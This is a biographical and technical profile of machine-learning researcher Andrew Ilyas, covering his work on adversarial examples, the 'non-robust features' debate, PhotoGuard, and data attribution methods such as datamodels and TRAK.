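# Andrew Ilyas: from MIT and the Madry lab to research on data attribution

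## Education, posts and main collaborators

Andrew Ilyas is a machine-learning researcher and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He studies why trained models behave as they do, especially how far their training data explain their successes and mistakes. Engineers can measure how often a model gets a test set right, but they are much worse at predicting which inputs it will get wrong in use, and worse still at explaining why. In the defence abstract for his doctoral thesis, *From Data, to Models, and Back*, Ilyas said he aimed to make machine learning "predictably reliable", so that developers "know when their models will work, when they will fail, and why".

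Ilyas first became known for work on adversarial examples, and since about 2022 his main subject has been data attribution. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns to do this from training data, a collection of examples, usually with the right answers attached, which an algorithm uses to set the model's internal numbers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, though a person would notice little or no difference. Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if the developers removed, added or reweighted particular training examples.

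### Degrees, fellowships and posts

All of Ilyas's degrees are from MIT. By 2018 he had bachelor's degrees in computer science and in mathematics and a Master of Engineering (MEng) in computer science, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). He was publishing before he had any of them. The CSAuthors bibliography, under *Andrew Ilyas*, begins with a 2014 conference paper on filtering Twitter messages for disaster management. The next entries, from 2017, are one paper on finding patterns in databases and two on adversarial examples.

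Ilyas wrote his MEng thesis, *On practical robustness of machine learning systems* (2018), under Constantinos Daskalakis. In it, he argued that adversarial examples were more than a theoretical worry. As evidence, he presented the first three-dimensional adversarial objects, which he had helped design with the student group LabSix, and showed that attackers could construct adversarial examples even with little power over the system. The thesis also proposed a possible defence using generative models, which learn to produce realistic data.

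Ilyas stayed at MIT for the PhD and defended the thesis on 23 August 2024. MIT issued it in February 2025. The electrical engineering and computer science department's *EECS 2025 Awards* (2025) lists Ilyas and Tobia Marcucci as joint winners of that year's George M. Sprowls PhD Thesis Award in Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making. Anish Athalye, who had worked with Ilyas on the three-dimensional objects, was one of two winners of the parallel Sprowls award in computer science.

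In May 2019, during his first year as a doctoral student, Ilyas won a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that treats advanced AI as a possible source of global catastrophe. It chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants and set aside about $2,325,000 for them over five years, or roughly $290,000 each. The selectors looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and, unusually for a doctoral fellowship, an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of research. Fellows were free to decide which research would be most valuable. Ilyas's entry lists robust and reliable learning systems and the principles behind modern methods, and doesn't mention catastrophe. Another fellow that year, Smitha Milli, described her goal as systems that are "more value-aligned". The award is good evidence that Open Philanthropy saw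 reliability research as relevant to its concerns, but weaker evidence of Ilyas's own views on AI risk in 2019.

After his defence, Ilyas moved to Stanford as a Stein Fellow in statistics, starting in the autumn quarter of 2024. The Stanford Department of Statistics wrote in *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* that he hoped to teach deep learning, algorithms, causal inference and optimization. His research fits in a statistics department because what a model would have done with different training data is a question about cause and effect, and much of his work answers it by experiment.

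The Future of Life Institute's profile, *Andrew Ilyas*, lists him as a professor at Carnegie Mellon. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, an April 2026 paper by Zhu, Truong and colleagues on whether language models' explanations help readers spot wrong answers, also gives Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation. Only Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Ilyas* gives his rank and department, calling him an assistant professor in the Software and Societal Systems Department. An editor declined that draft on 17 April 2026, and it carries a warning about text from language models, so the department is probable at best. His start date is even less certain. It presumably falls after the Stanford fellowship began, but the affiliation in the paper doesn't show that he had started by April 2026, because academics often print a new affiliation before the job starts.

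### Two advisers

Daskalakis supervised Ilyas's master's thesis alone and his doctorate jointly with Aleksander Madry. The thesis record, the award notice and the biography for a UC San Diego seminar, *Making Machine Learning Predictably Reliable*, all name both men. People often describe Ilyas as a product of Madry's laboratory, and Madry co-authored most of his best-known papers. MIT CSAIL's profile *Andrew Ilyas*, last updated in February 2020, lists one project for him, "Reliable and Robust Machine Learning", led by Madry.

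Daskalakis is a theoretical computer scientist, best known for results on how hard it is to compute equilibria in games. With him, Ilyas wrote papers on training generative models, regression from incomplete samples, and estimating what bidders in an auction are willing to pay. These papers start from a precise mathematical model of how the data arose and end in a theorem, while his papers with Madry more often start from a trained network and a large number of experiments.

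Madry's group first became known for its work on robustness. *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness* (2021), the doctoral thesis of Dimitris Tsipras, another of Madry's students, illustrates that period well. Tsipras began with methods for training models to withstand small worst-case changes to their inputs. He then compared these models with ordinary ones and found that they may have to rely on different features of the input, and sometimes lose accuracy as a result. The features they use agree better with human perception. The last part of the thesis moves from deliberate attacks to ordinary deployment, where models encounter data that differ from their training data.

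The group later moved further in that direction. The Madry Lab describes its research as largely about the exact role of data in decisions made with machine learning, and about distribution shift, the mismatch between training and deployment, which Tsipras had reached by the end of his thesis. It also builds software, some of it with Ilyas. 3DB uses three-dimensional rendering to debug vision models, so a researcher can turn an object or change its surroundings and see where the model fails. FFCV speeds up data loading during training, which makes it more practical to train the many models needed to study how a model depends on its data.

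Six people from this circle co-wrote several papers with Ilyas. The table lists some of each person's papers with him. The period runs from their first shared paper to their last in the CSAuthors list, which ends in 2025.

| Collaborator | Period | Papers with Ilyas (selection) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logan Engstrom | 2017–2025 | Three-dimensional adversarial objects; the 2019 paper on features; policy gradients; datamodels; metagradients |
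| Shibani Santurkar | 2018–2022 | Batch normalization; the 2019 paper on features; policy gradients; 3DB |
| Dimitris Tsipras | 2018–2020 | Batch normalization; the 2019 paper on features; policy gradients; flaws in the ImageNet benchmark |
| Guillaume Leclerc | 2022–2023 | 3DB; datamodels; FFCV; TRAK; protecting photographs from AI editing |
| Sung Min Park | 2022–2025 | Datamodels; TRAK; comparing learning algorithms; machine unlearning |
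| Kristian Georgiev | 2023–2025 | TRAK; backdoor attacks; selecting data to help neglected subgroups; machine unlearning |

(Datamodels and TRAK are methods of data attribution, metagradients are a way to work out how choices made before training affect the finished model, and machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen examples from a model that has already learned from them.)

The table shows that Ilyas's main collaborators changed along with his research subject. Santurkar and Tsipras belong mostly to the robustness years, while Park, Leclerc and Georgiev first appear with the work on data attribution. Engstrom is the exception, as he and Ilyas were already writing together as undergraduates and were still doing so in 2025.

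The *Andrew Ilyas* bibliography lists at least 51 papers from 2014 to 2025. This count somewhat overstates his output, because it often includes the preprint and the conference version of the same work as separate entries.

### The plan of the doctoral thesis

Ilyas drew his thesis, *From Data, to Models, and Back* (2025), from many joint papers and organised it around the machine-learning "pipeline", the chain of decisions that leads from raw data to a model in use. Its four parts cover decisions about model deployment, dataset creation, data collection and algorithm selection. In each part, Ilyas used targeted experiments to find the principle that governs a system's behaviour, then condensed it into a simple conceptual model that engineers can use to reason about existing systems and design better ones.

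The thesis begins with deployment, although deployment comes last in practice. The reason is in the abstract for the defence. Adversarial examples arise when someone uses a finished model, and Ilyas presented them as a case study in how badly human intuition predicts what models do. If intuition fails there, it may well fail at the earlier stages too, so each of them needs its own investigation. Dataset creation concerns which examples to train on, which is the question data attribution addresses. Data collection concerns how those examples reached the developer, and algorithm selection concerns what difference the learning method makes once the data are fixed.

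In the abstract, Ilyas compares the goal to the way people build buildings and airplanes, safely and with a firm grasp of the underlying principles. Ilyas presents this as an ambition, something a "fully realized" understanding would allow. Two groups of papers, one on data collection and one on learning algorithms, indicate how far the approach gets on particular problems.

### When the data select themselves

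Ilyas wrote *What Makes a Good Fisherman?* with Daskalakis, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and Manolis Zampetakis. It appeared in 2023 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The title comes from a 1951 puzzle by the economist A. D. Roy, who imagined a village where everyone either hunts or fishes, whichever pays them better. A researcher wants to know how skills affect income from fishing, but can only observe people who chose to fish.

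Those people are not a fair sample. Suppose each villager would earn either 8 or 12 from fishing and, independently, either 8 or 12 from hunting, with even odds. If everyone fished, the average income would be 10. But if each villager chooses the trade that pays them more, and flips a coin when both pay the same, three in four of those who fish earn 12, and their average is 11. Collecting more data does not correct this, since a million fishermen would also average 11.

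The paper treats this as a problem in linear regression. There are k linear models (one for each trade, say), and for a person with characteristics x, model j gives the outcome

yⱼ = wⱼ · x + εⱼ

where wⱼ is the list of weights to recover and εⱼ is random noise. The researcher sees x and only one of the k outcomes, for example the largest. Ordinary regression assumes that the noise averages out to zero whatever x is. Here it does not, because an outcome is more likely to become visible when its noise happens to be high, and the size of the distortion itself depends on x. The estimated weights therefore come out wrong.

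The problem is easier when the researcher can see which model produced the outcome, for example when the data show that a person fished and earned 12. For that case the paper gives an algorithm that recovers all the weights to any chosen accuracy ε. The data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially in k, 1/ε and the number of characteristics. The algorithm also works for selection rules other than "take the largest".

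In the harder version, the data show the outcome but not the trade that produced it. Before this paper, nobody knew whether even unlimited data would determine the weights. The paper proves that they would when the visible outcome is the largest. For two models, it again gives an efficient algorithm. For more, the computation required grows exponentially in a polynomial of k, the number of models, and the method reaches only limited accuracy. The results are therefore less practical than those for the easier version. In both versions, the theorems require linear outcomes and a known selection rule. A real village where some people fish because their parents did would not meet the second condition.

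### Explanations that did not survive a test

In their papers on learning algorithms, Ilyas and his collaborators instead take a widely used method and test the accepted explanation for why it works.

Batch normalization was such a method. A neural network consists of layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. During training, the network sees a small batch of examples at a time. Batch normalization takes each of those numbers, subtracts its mean μ over the batch, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β, so a number a becomes γ(a − μ)/σ + β. Networks with this step train faster and more dependably. In 2015 its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, had attributed the improvement to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the later layers' inputs as the early layers learn.

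In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras, Ilyas and Madry tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They added random noise after each normalization step and changed the noise's mean and spread throughout training, so that the later layers' inputs shifted even more than in an ordinary network. If steadier inputs were the source of the benefit, the noise should have removed it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as one with normal batch normalization, and better than one without it.

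Their alternative explanation concerns the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each training step moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the loss changes abruptly, the best direction soon changes too, so the steps have to be small. They measured the loss along these directions and found that batch normalization makes it smoother, which makes larger steps safe. They also proved a version of this effect mathematically. I think the noise experiment is the stronger half of the paper.

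The noise experiment is the stronger half of the paper. It rules out the old explanation fairly clearly for the networks they tested, but smoothness could be only part of the new explanation.

Policy-gradient methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The program follows a policy, which gives a probability to each action in each situation. Training runs the policy for a while, uses those runs to estimate the direction of change that would raise the expected reward fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Ilyas, Engstrom, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues compared this textbook account with practice. With the number of runs practitioners normally use, separate estimates of the best direction often agreed poorly with one another and with the true direction. These methods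 also train a second network to predict future reward, which should make the estimates less noisy. That network fitted its training targets well but predicted the true values badly, and it reduced the noise only modestly.

The same group then studied two popular versions of the method in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (2020). Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how far the policy can move in one step. Its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), replaces that limit with a simpler rule called clipping, and usually earned more reward. But the standard PPO code also contained small additions that its published description had left out or treated as details, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually shrinking the step size. Engstrom, Ilyas and the others switched these on and off separately from the clipping. On the simulated control tasks they tested, the additions accounted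 for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO and also changed how well the policy stayed within the intended limit.

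## The 3D-printed turtle and the explanation of adversarial examples

By 2017, researchers had known about adversarial examples for several years, but it was less clear whether they mattered outside the laboratory. An attacker who controls the digital image can tune every pixel. A camera in a moving car, however, photographs an object from many distances and angles, and an attacker's changes to the object might fail from most of them.

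Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that adversarial examples fail under many viewing conditions. They photographed stop signs from a car, made adversarial versions with three existing methods, and photographed printouts of them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one of the methods, 32% of the attacks on a stop-sign detector no longer worked at 0.5 metres, and 86% at 1.5 metres. They asked whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

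Ilyas was a sophomore when he and his friends set out to refute a study, according to MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?* "We thought, there's no way that's true!" he recalled. The article doesn't name the study, but the paper by Lu and colleagues fits the description, and the students cited it in their reply. They worked as LabSix, an independent group run entirely by students and named after Course 6, MIT's degree in electrical engineering and computer science. The group's two papers list five people, none of them faculty: Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Ilyas, Kevin Kwok and Jessy Lin. Ilyas finished his first degrees early and was a master's student by the time MIT publicised the work in late 2017.

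### Expectation Over Transformation

Researchers usually make an adversarial example by searching near an image for the version that the classifier is most likely to assign to some wrong class. The search considers only one picture, so the result may stop working when someone rotates it. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) included viewing conditions such as rotation in the search, a method they called Expectation Over Transformation (EOT).

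For a solid object, the attacker controls the colour pattern on its surface. Call the original pattern x and the altered one x′. A transformation t turns a pattern into a picture of the object from one particular angle and distance, under particular lighting. EOT looks for the x′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[log P(c | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

E is the average over transformations t drawn at random from a chosen distribution T. P(c | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class c when it receives the picture t(x′). The function d measures how different the altered and original objects look from the same viewpoint, using a colour scale on which equal distances look like about equal differences to people. The number λ sets how heavily the method penalises visible change. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so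 a pattern that works perfectly from the front but fails completely from behind scores badly.

At each step, the program draws a batch of 40 views, calculates how a small change to each part of the surface would affect the average score, and adjusts the pattern. This requires a derivative through the rendering software. Athalye and colleagues could calculate it because, for a fixed viewpoint, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant. For objects they meant to print, they also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

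They printed a turtle and a baseball and randomly chose "rifle" as the target class for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. Google's InceptionV3 classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both correctly. The students walked around each altered object and took 100 photographs. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of them, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31, and labelled it correctly in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

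LabSix announced in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) that the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", which overstates an 82% result. But 82% is enough to show that robust physical examples exist, which answers the question Lu and colleagues had asked. It doesn't contradict their measurements, because they had tested attacks that were not designed to survive a change of viewpoint. Much of their work also concerned detectors, which find objects within a scene, whereas the students fooled a classifier that gives one label to a whole picture.

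The students also needed full access to the classifier's internals, and a pattern might not fool the classifier outside the range of conditions they simulated. Covering a wider range generally requires a more visible change to the object. In MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, the team cautioned that there was no evidence of anyone using such objects, which are slow and expensive to print.

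In a follow-up, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers without access to their internals. They estimated the best way to change an image from the classifier's answers to many slightly different copies of it. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 test images, with a median of 11,550 queries per image, and also fooled Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. The press covered both papers widely. LabSix lists more than 20 stories on the turtle alone. Morris (2017) covered the follow-up in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, reporting how the students got a photo of guns classified as a helicopter but noting that this attack altered only flat digital images.

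### Why adversarial examples exist

None of this explained why classifiers have the weakness. Most researchers treated it as a malfunction, perhaps caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On that view, the weakness should gradually disappear as models improve.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), a paper from Madry's group. They argued that classifiers learn whatever patterns predict the right answer, including some so faint that people don't notice them. An attacker can reverse these faint patterns with an equally faint change. The classifier then goes wrong because it relies on real information in a form that is easy to tamper with.

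Their definitions use the case of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker may make, where Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes:

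E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the correct label on average, but an attacker can make that agreement negative. If a measure of ear shape has an average agreement of 0.6 with the label "cat", and an attacker can reduce this only to 0.4, ear shape is robust. If a barely visible texture also has an agreement of 0.6, but the attacker can reduce it to −0.5, the texture is non-robust. Ordinary training favors both features equally because it doesn't account for attacks. Adversarial training uses the most damaging allowed version of each image, so relying on the texture increases the model's training loss.

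#### Removing the non-robust features

If this account is right, a dataset without non-robust features should produce a robust classifier even with ordinary training. Nobody can list a neural network's features by hand, so the authors used an adversarially trained model to filter out the non-robust ones. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

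For each training photograph, they picked a second one at random and changed the second one's pixels until the robust model's last internal layer gave nearly the same numbers for both. They gave the altered image the first photograph's label. The patterns that the robust model uses therefore still matched the label, while everything else came from an unrelated picture and did not help predict it. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the robust one. The attack sizes below are straight-line distances between the altered and original images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

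| Training method and images | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

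Changing only the data raised accuracy under the smaller attack from about 4% to 48%. The control shows that the rebuilding process alone doesn't cause this increase. But 48% is far below what adversarial training achieves, so the filter either lost some robust information or let some non-robust patterns through.

#### Learning from labels that look wrong

By contrast, the paper's best-known experiment tries to leave only non-robust features as a guide to the right answer. For example, the researchers changed a photograph of a dog very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier classified it as a frog, and then stored it in a new training set with the label "frog". They did the same with every image, always using the next class on the list as the new label, so to a person every label in the new set is wrong.

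They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 43.7% right, when guessing would give 10%. In another version they chose the target classes at random, and accuracy was 63.3%. On a version of the ImageNet photo collection with nine groups of animals, accuracy was 64.4% in the first version of the experiment and 87.9% with random targets.

This result is strange because a person who learned from the new set would learn to call dogs frogs, and would then get ordinary photographs wrong. The network had never been given a correctly labelled frog, but it could recognise real ones. Its "frog" images had only the faint pattern that the attack had added in common with real frogs, so that pattern must also occur in real photographs of frogs and help to identify them. If the attack had only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, the new network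 would have learned nothing useful.

A check supports this reading. The authors used a robust model to design the changes, which should leave few useful non-robust patterns in them. Accuracy on the correct labels fell to 5.8%. The network now learned what a person would have learned, and its predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time.

The account also explains why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and his coauthors trained five network designs on the mislabelled images and found that the original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

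Finally, they analysed a case simple enough for proofs. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class, which may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A small step in a narrow direction is large relative to the spread of the data, so the best ordinary classifier gives that direction a lot of weight. An attacker who can move an input up to a fixed distance can exploit this. The researchers proved that, for a given total spread, vulnerability is lowest when the clouds are equally wide in all directions. They also proved that robust training finds the correct centres but learns a more rounded shape than the clouds have. The proofs make the idea precise, but they can't show that photographs behave like bell-shaped clouds.

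### The objections in Distill

The paper caused enough argument that Distill, an online machine-learning journal, invited researchers to test it and published six comments with the authors' replies. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the editors reported no failed replications, so the dispute was about what the results meant. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, reproduced the experiment with wrong-looking labels.

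Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack might also add faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a linear model using only provably robust features. On the set with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal photographs, so robust features explain part of that result. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that matches the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger. On the set with shifted labels, the linear model scored 6.81%, which is below chance. Ilyas and his coauthors replied that they had designed the shifted labels for this reason, since the robust features there point to the wrong answer. The 43.7% result from that set is therefore more reliable, though it is lower.

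Another worry was that almost any labels produced by a trained model might carry information about it. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images still reached 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the original experiment was a special case of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Ilyas and his coauthors agreed that something is transferred between the models, but said it was the features, as they had claimed all along. Wallace's experiment makes the original result less mysterious by showing that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes, but it doesn't explain why adversarial changes should carry useful information.

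In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. Only 1.7% of these attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% of standard ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels using these attacks, accuracy on normal photographs was only 2.8%, apparently because the attacks contained no useful pattern to learn.

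Nakkiran also designed a task with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The classifier must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a large network that memorised the wrong labels failed under changes of 0.01.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted all this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Their point, they wrote, was that fixing the bugs will not make the problem disappear. They had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the dataset alone is responsible. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace. Nakkiran's attacks produced labels that matched a trained model's answers just as well, but a new network learned nothing useful from them, so matching a model's answers can't be enough for a new network to learn.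 This is a good reply. The original paper had already conceded in a footnote that bugs exist, but its title contradicts this, and it was reasonable for readers to take the title literally.

Nakkiran called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every dataset has features that satisfy it. Goh noted in another comment that a useful robust feature mixed with useless fragile noise would also qualify. The authors agreed that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that their experiments rule them out. If the features had been such mixtures, a network trained on the shifted labels would have failed the normal test.

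The other problem concerns which features networks prefer. The authors stressed that their network learned the faint patterns better than the visible ones. It agreed with the correct labels 43.7% of the time and with the shifted labels only 16.2%. In one of Nakkiran's replications, which limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, the network agreed with the correct labels 23.7% of the time and with the shifted labels 40.4%. So non-robust features influence what networks learn, but whether they dominate seems to depend on the attack.

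### Where the explanation stands

Later work has mostly kept the central finding but narrowed its interpretation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that non-robust features often respond to small patterns that normally occur together with larger ones that people recognise. These features would then be less alien than the original account implied, and more like a scrap of fur texture.

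*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a harder test, examining whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations of images from non-robust features alone. According to the summary of this line of work in *Natural Jammers* (2026), these features help only when a network learns from labels. That makes them look more like shortcuts for one kind of training than general facts about the visual world. However, the 2023 experiments extracted the features from models trained with labels, which may have favoured patterns suited to that kind of training.

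*Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. This is compatible with the 2019 definition, which only requires a feature to help on average, but it means that non-robust features can cause errors even without an attacker.

Other recent papers start from the theory. *Ignition Phase* (2025), on faster adversarial training, treats reliance on non-robust features as the main cause of vulnerability. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images but uses a different definition, in which a feature is non-robust if a tiny change makes it point to a different class. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes why adversarially trained models drop non-robust features. In superposition, networks store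 many features in overlapping form, and the paper's hypothesis is that non-robust features raise the loss under attack and also interfere with the features stored alongside them.

Nakkiran's objection has also lasted. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights, and notes that the 2019 theory doesn't cover the bugs. Only the modest claim in the authors' replies has therefore held up, that useful non-robust features exist and cause many adversarial examples. It is still unclear how many, and there is no agreed definition for counting them.

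### PhotoGuard

In 2023, Ilyas helped use the same kind of perturbation to protect photographs from AI editing. With Hadi Salman, Alaa Khaddaj, Guillaume Leclerc and Madry, he wrote *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, which introduced PhotoGuard. Image-generating models let anyone take a photograph from the internet and put the person in it into a false scene. PhotoGuard makes a nearly invisible change to the photograph before its owner posts it, so that the models produce unrealistic results when someone later tries to edit it.

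The simpler of PhotoGuard's two methods targets the encoder, the part of the model that compresses a photograph x into a list of numbers, Enc(x), before editing. PhotoGuard searches for a small change δ that brings Enc(x + δ) as close as possible to the list for an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. The model then works from a list that no longer resembles that of the original photograph. The other method targets the final edited picture. It works better but takes much more computing power, because the calculation has to run through several steps of the image-generating process.

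The protection has serious limits. It does nothing for copies that are already online, and an editor can try to remove it by cropping, rotating or adding noise to the picture. Pedro Sandoval-Segura, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein found in 2023 that even JPEG compression could defeat it. Methods such as EOT, which were designed to withstand such alterations, could make the protection harder to remove. A bigger problem is that PhotoGuard designs each change against a known model, and the change may not work on newer models released while the photograph is still online. Salman and his co-authors therefore argued that the companies that build these models should provide the protection themselves and keep it working on later versions.

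## Datamodels and TRAK: predicting a model's output from its training data

The experiments with wrong-looking labels had shown that a classifier can rely on patterns no person would pick out, so looking through the training photographs is a poor way to find out what a model will learn from them. A researcher can instead measure this by changing the training data, retraining, and checking what the new model does differently.

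Ilyas drew this connection in talks in 2024. His abstract for a February seminar at the University of Waterloo moves directly from adversarial examples, his usual case of failed intuition, to measuring how training data affect predictions. His abstract for Georgia Tech's *SCS Faculty Candidate Seminar* in April follows a similar order. In an August interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Adversarial Examples and Data Modelling*, he discusses his data attribution work for about 37 minutes before the 2019 paper on features comes up. All of these accounts are retrospective, since his first paper on data attribution came out in February 2022.

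### How a datamodel works

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues asked what a model would do with a particular photograph if it had been trained on different data. An exact answer requires a new training run for every change to the data, so they looked for a simple formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the result without retraining.

Take a training set of d examples and one input x, such as a test photograph. The procedure has four steps:

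1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed share of the training set, such as half.
2. Train a new model from scratch on that subset.
3. Record the model's margin on x, which is its score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means a right answer.
4. Repeat this m times, then find the list of weights θ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

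(1/m) · Σᵢ (θ · sᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ · ‖θ‖₁

Here sᵢ is a list of d ones and zeros showing which examples subset i contained, and fᵢ is the margin of the model trained on it. The first term is the average squared error of the prediction. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which reflects the assumption that a model's answer on one photograph depends on only a small part of the training set.

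The formula uses only whether each training image was present, not what it looks like. Each weight therefore estimates how much including that example raises or lowers the margin on x. The researchers preferred the margin to a record of right and wrong answers because it also captures how confident the model was. They could reuse the same trained models for every test photograph, so 10,000 datamodels needed hardly more training than one.

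### A small example

Suppose x is a photograph of a cat and the training set has four images. Image A is an almost identical photograph of the same cat, B shows another cat, C a dog in a similar pose, and D a truck. The fitted weights are +2 for A, +1 for B, −1.5 for C and 0 for D. The predicted margin for any subset is the sum of the weights of the images in it.

To test the weights, a researcher trains several new models on each pair of images and averages their margins. The numbers are invented:

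| Training images | Predicted margin | Predicted rank | Measured margin | Measured rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3.0 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| A and D | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| B and D | 1.0 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 4 | 1.1 | 3 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 5 | −0.9 | 6 |
| C and D | −1.5 | 6 | −0.7 | 5 |

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this kind of comparison into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It is the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs over random subsets of the training set. Four of the six pairs here are out of place by one rank, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the usual formula for n subsets gives

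LDS = 1 − 6 · 4 / (n · (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89

A score of 1 means the predicted order is perfect, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. The LDS for a whole test set is the average of the scores for its inputs. Because the LDS compares only the order, multiplying every weight by ten would not change it.

The weights also predict the effect of removing an image from the full set. With all four images, the predicted margin is 2 + 1 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.5, so the model should recognise the cat. Without A, the near-copy of the photograph, the margin falls to −0.5, so the model should get the photograph wrong.

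### Four million training runs

Ilyas and his coauthors applied the method to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and to Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite images labelled by what they show, such as a port or an arena. They trained about 3.15 million networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and 825,000 on subsets of Functional Map of the World. The subsets ranged from 10% to 75% of the training data.

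The team could do this largely because of FFCV, a data-loading library that Ilyas had helped build. Graphics processors often sit idle during training while the rest of the computer reads and prepares the next images. Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023) explain in *FFCV* that the library stores images in a format that is quick to read, keeps them in memory, and fetches the next ones while the processor is still busy. It also compiles the code that prepares the images so that it runs faster. Slides from a talk on datamodels at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, mention training about 500,000 classifiers and cite FFCV as the way to do it.

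With this code, a small network trained on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds on one A100 processor and reached 90% accuracy. A machine with eight of these processors could train 40,000 such networks a day, so the 300,000 that the team trained on half-size subsets would take about a week.

For new random subsets of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 networks trained on each subset. Pooling all the test photographs raises this figure, because some are easy whatever the training data. But the predictions were also close when Ilyas and colleagues plotted single photographs separately.

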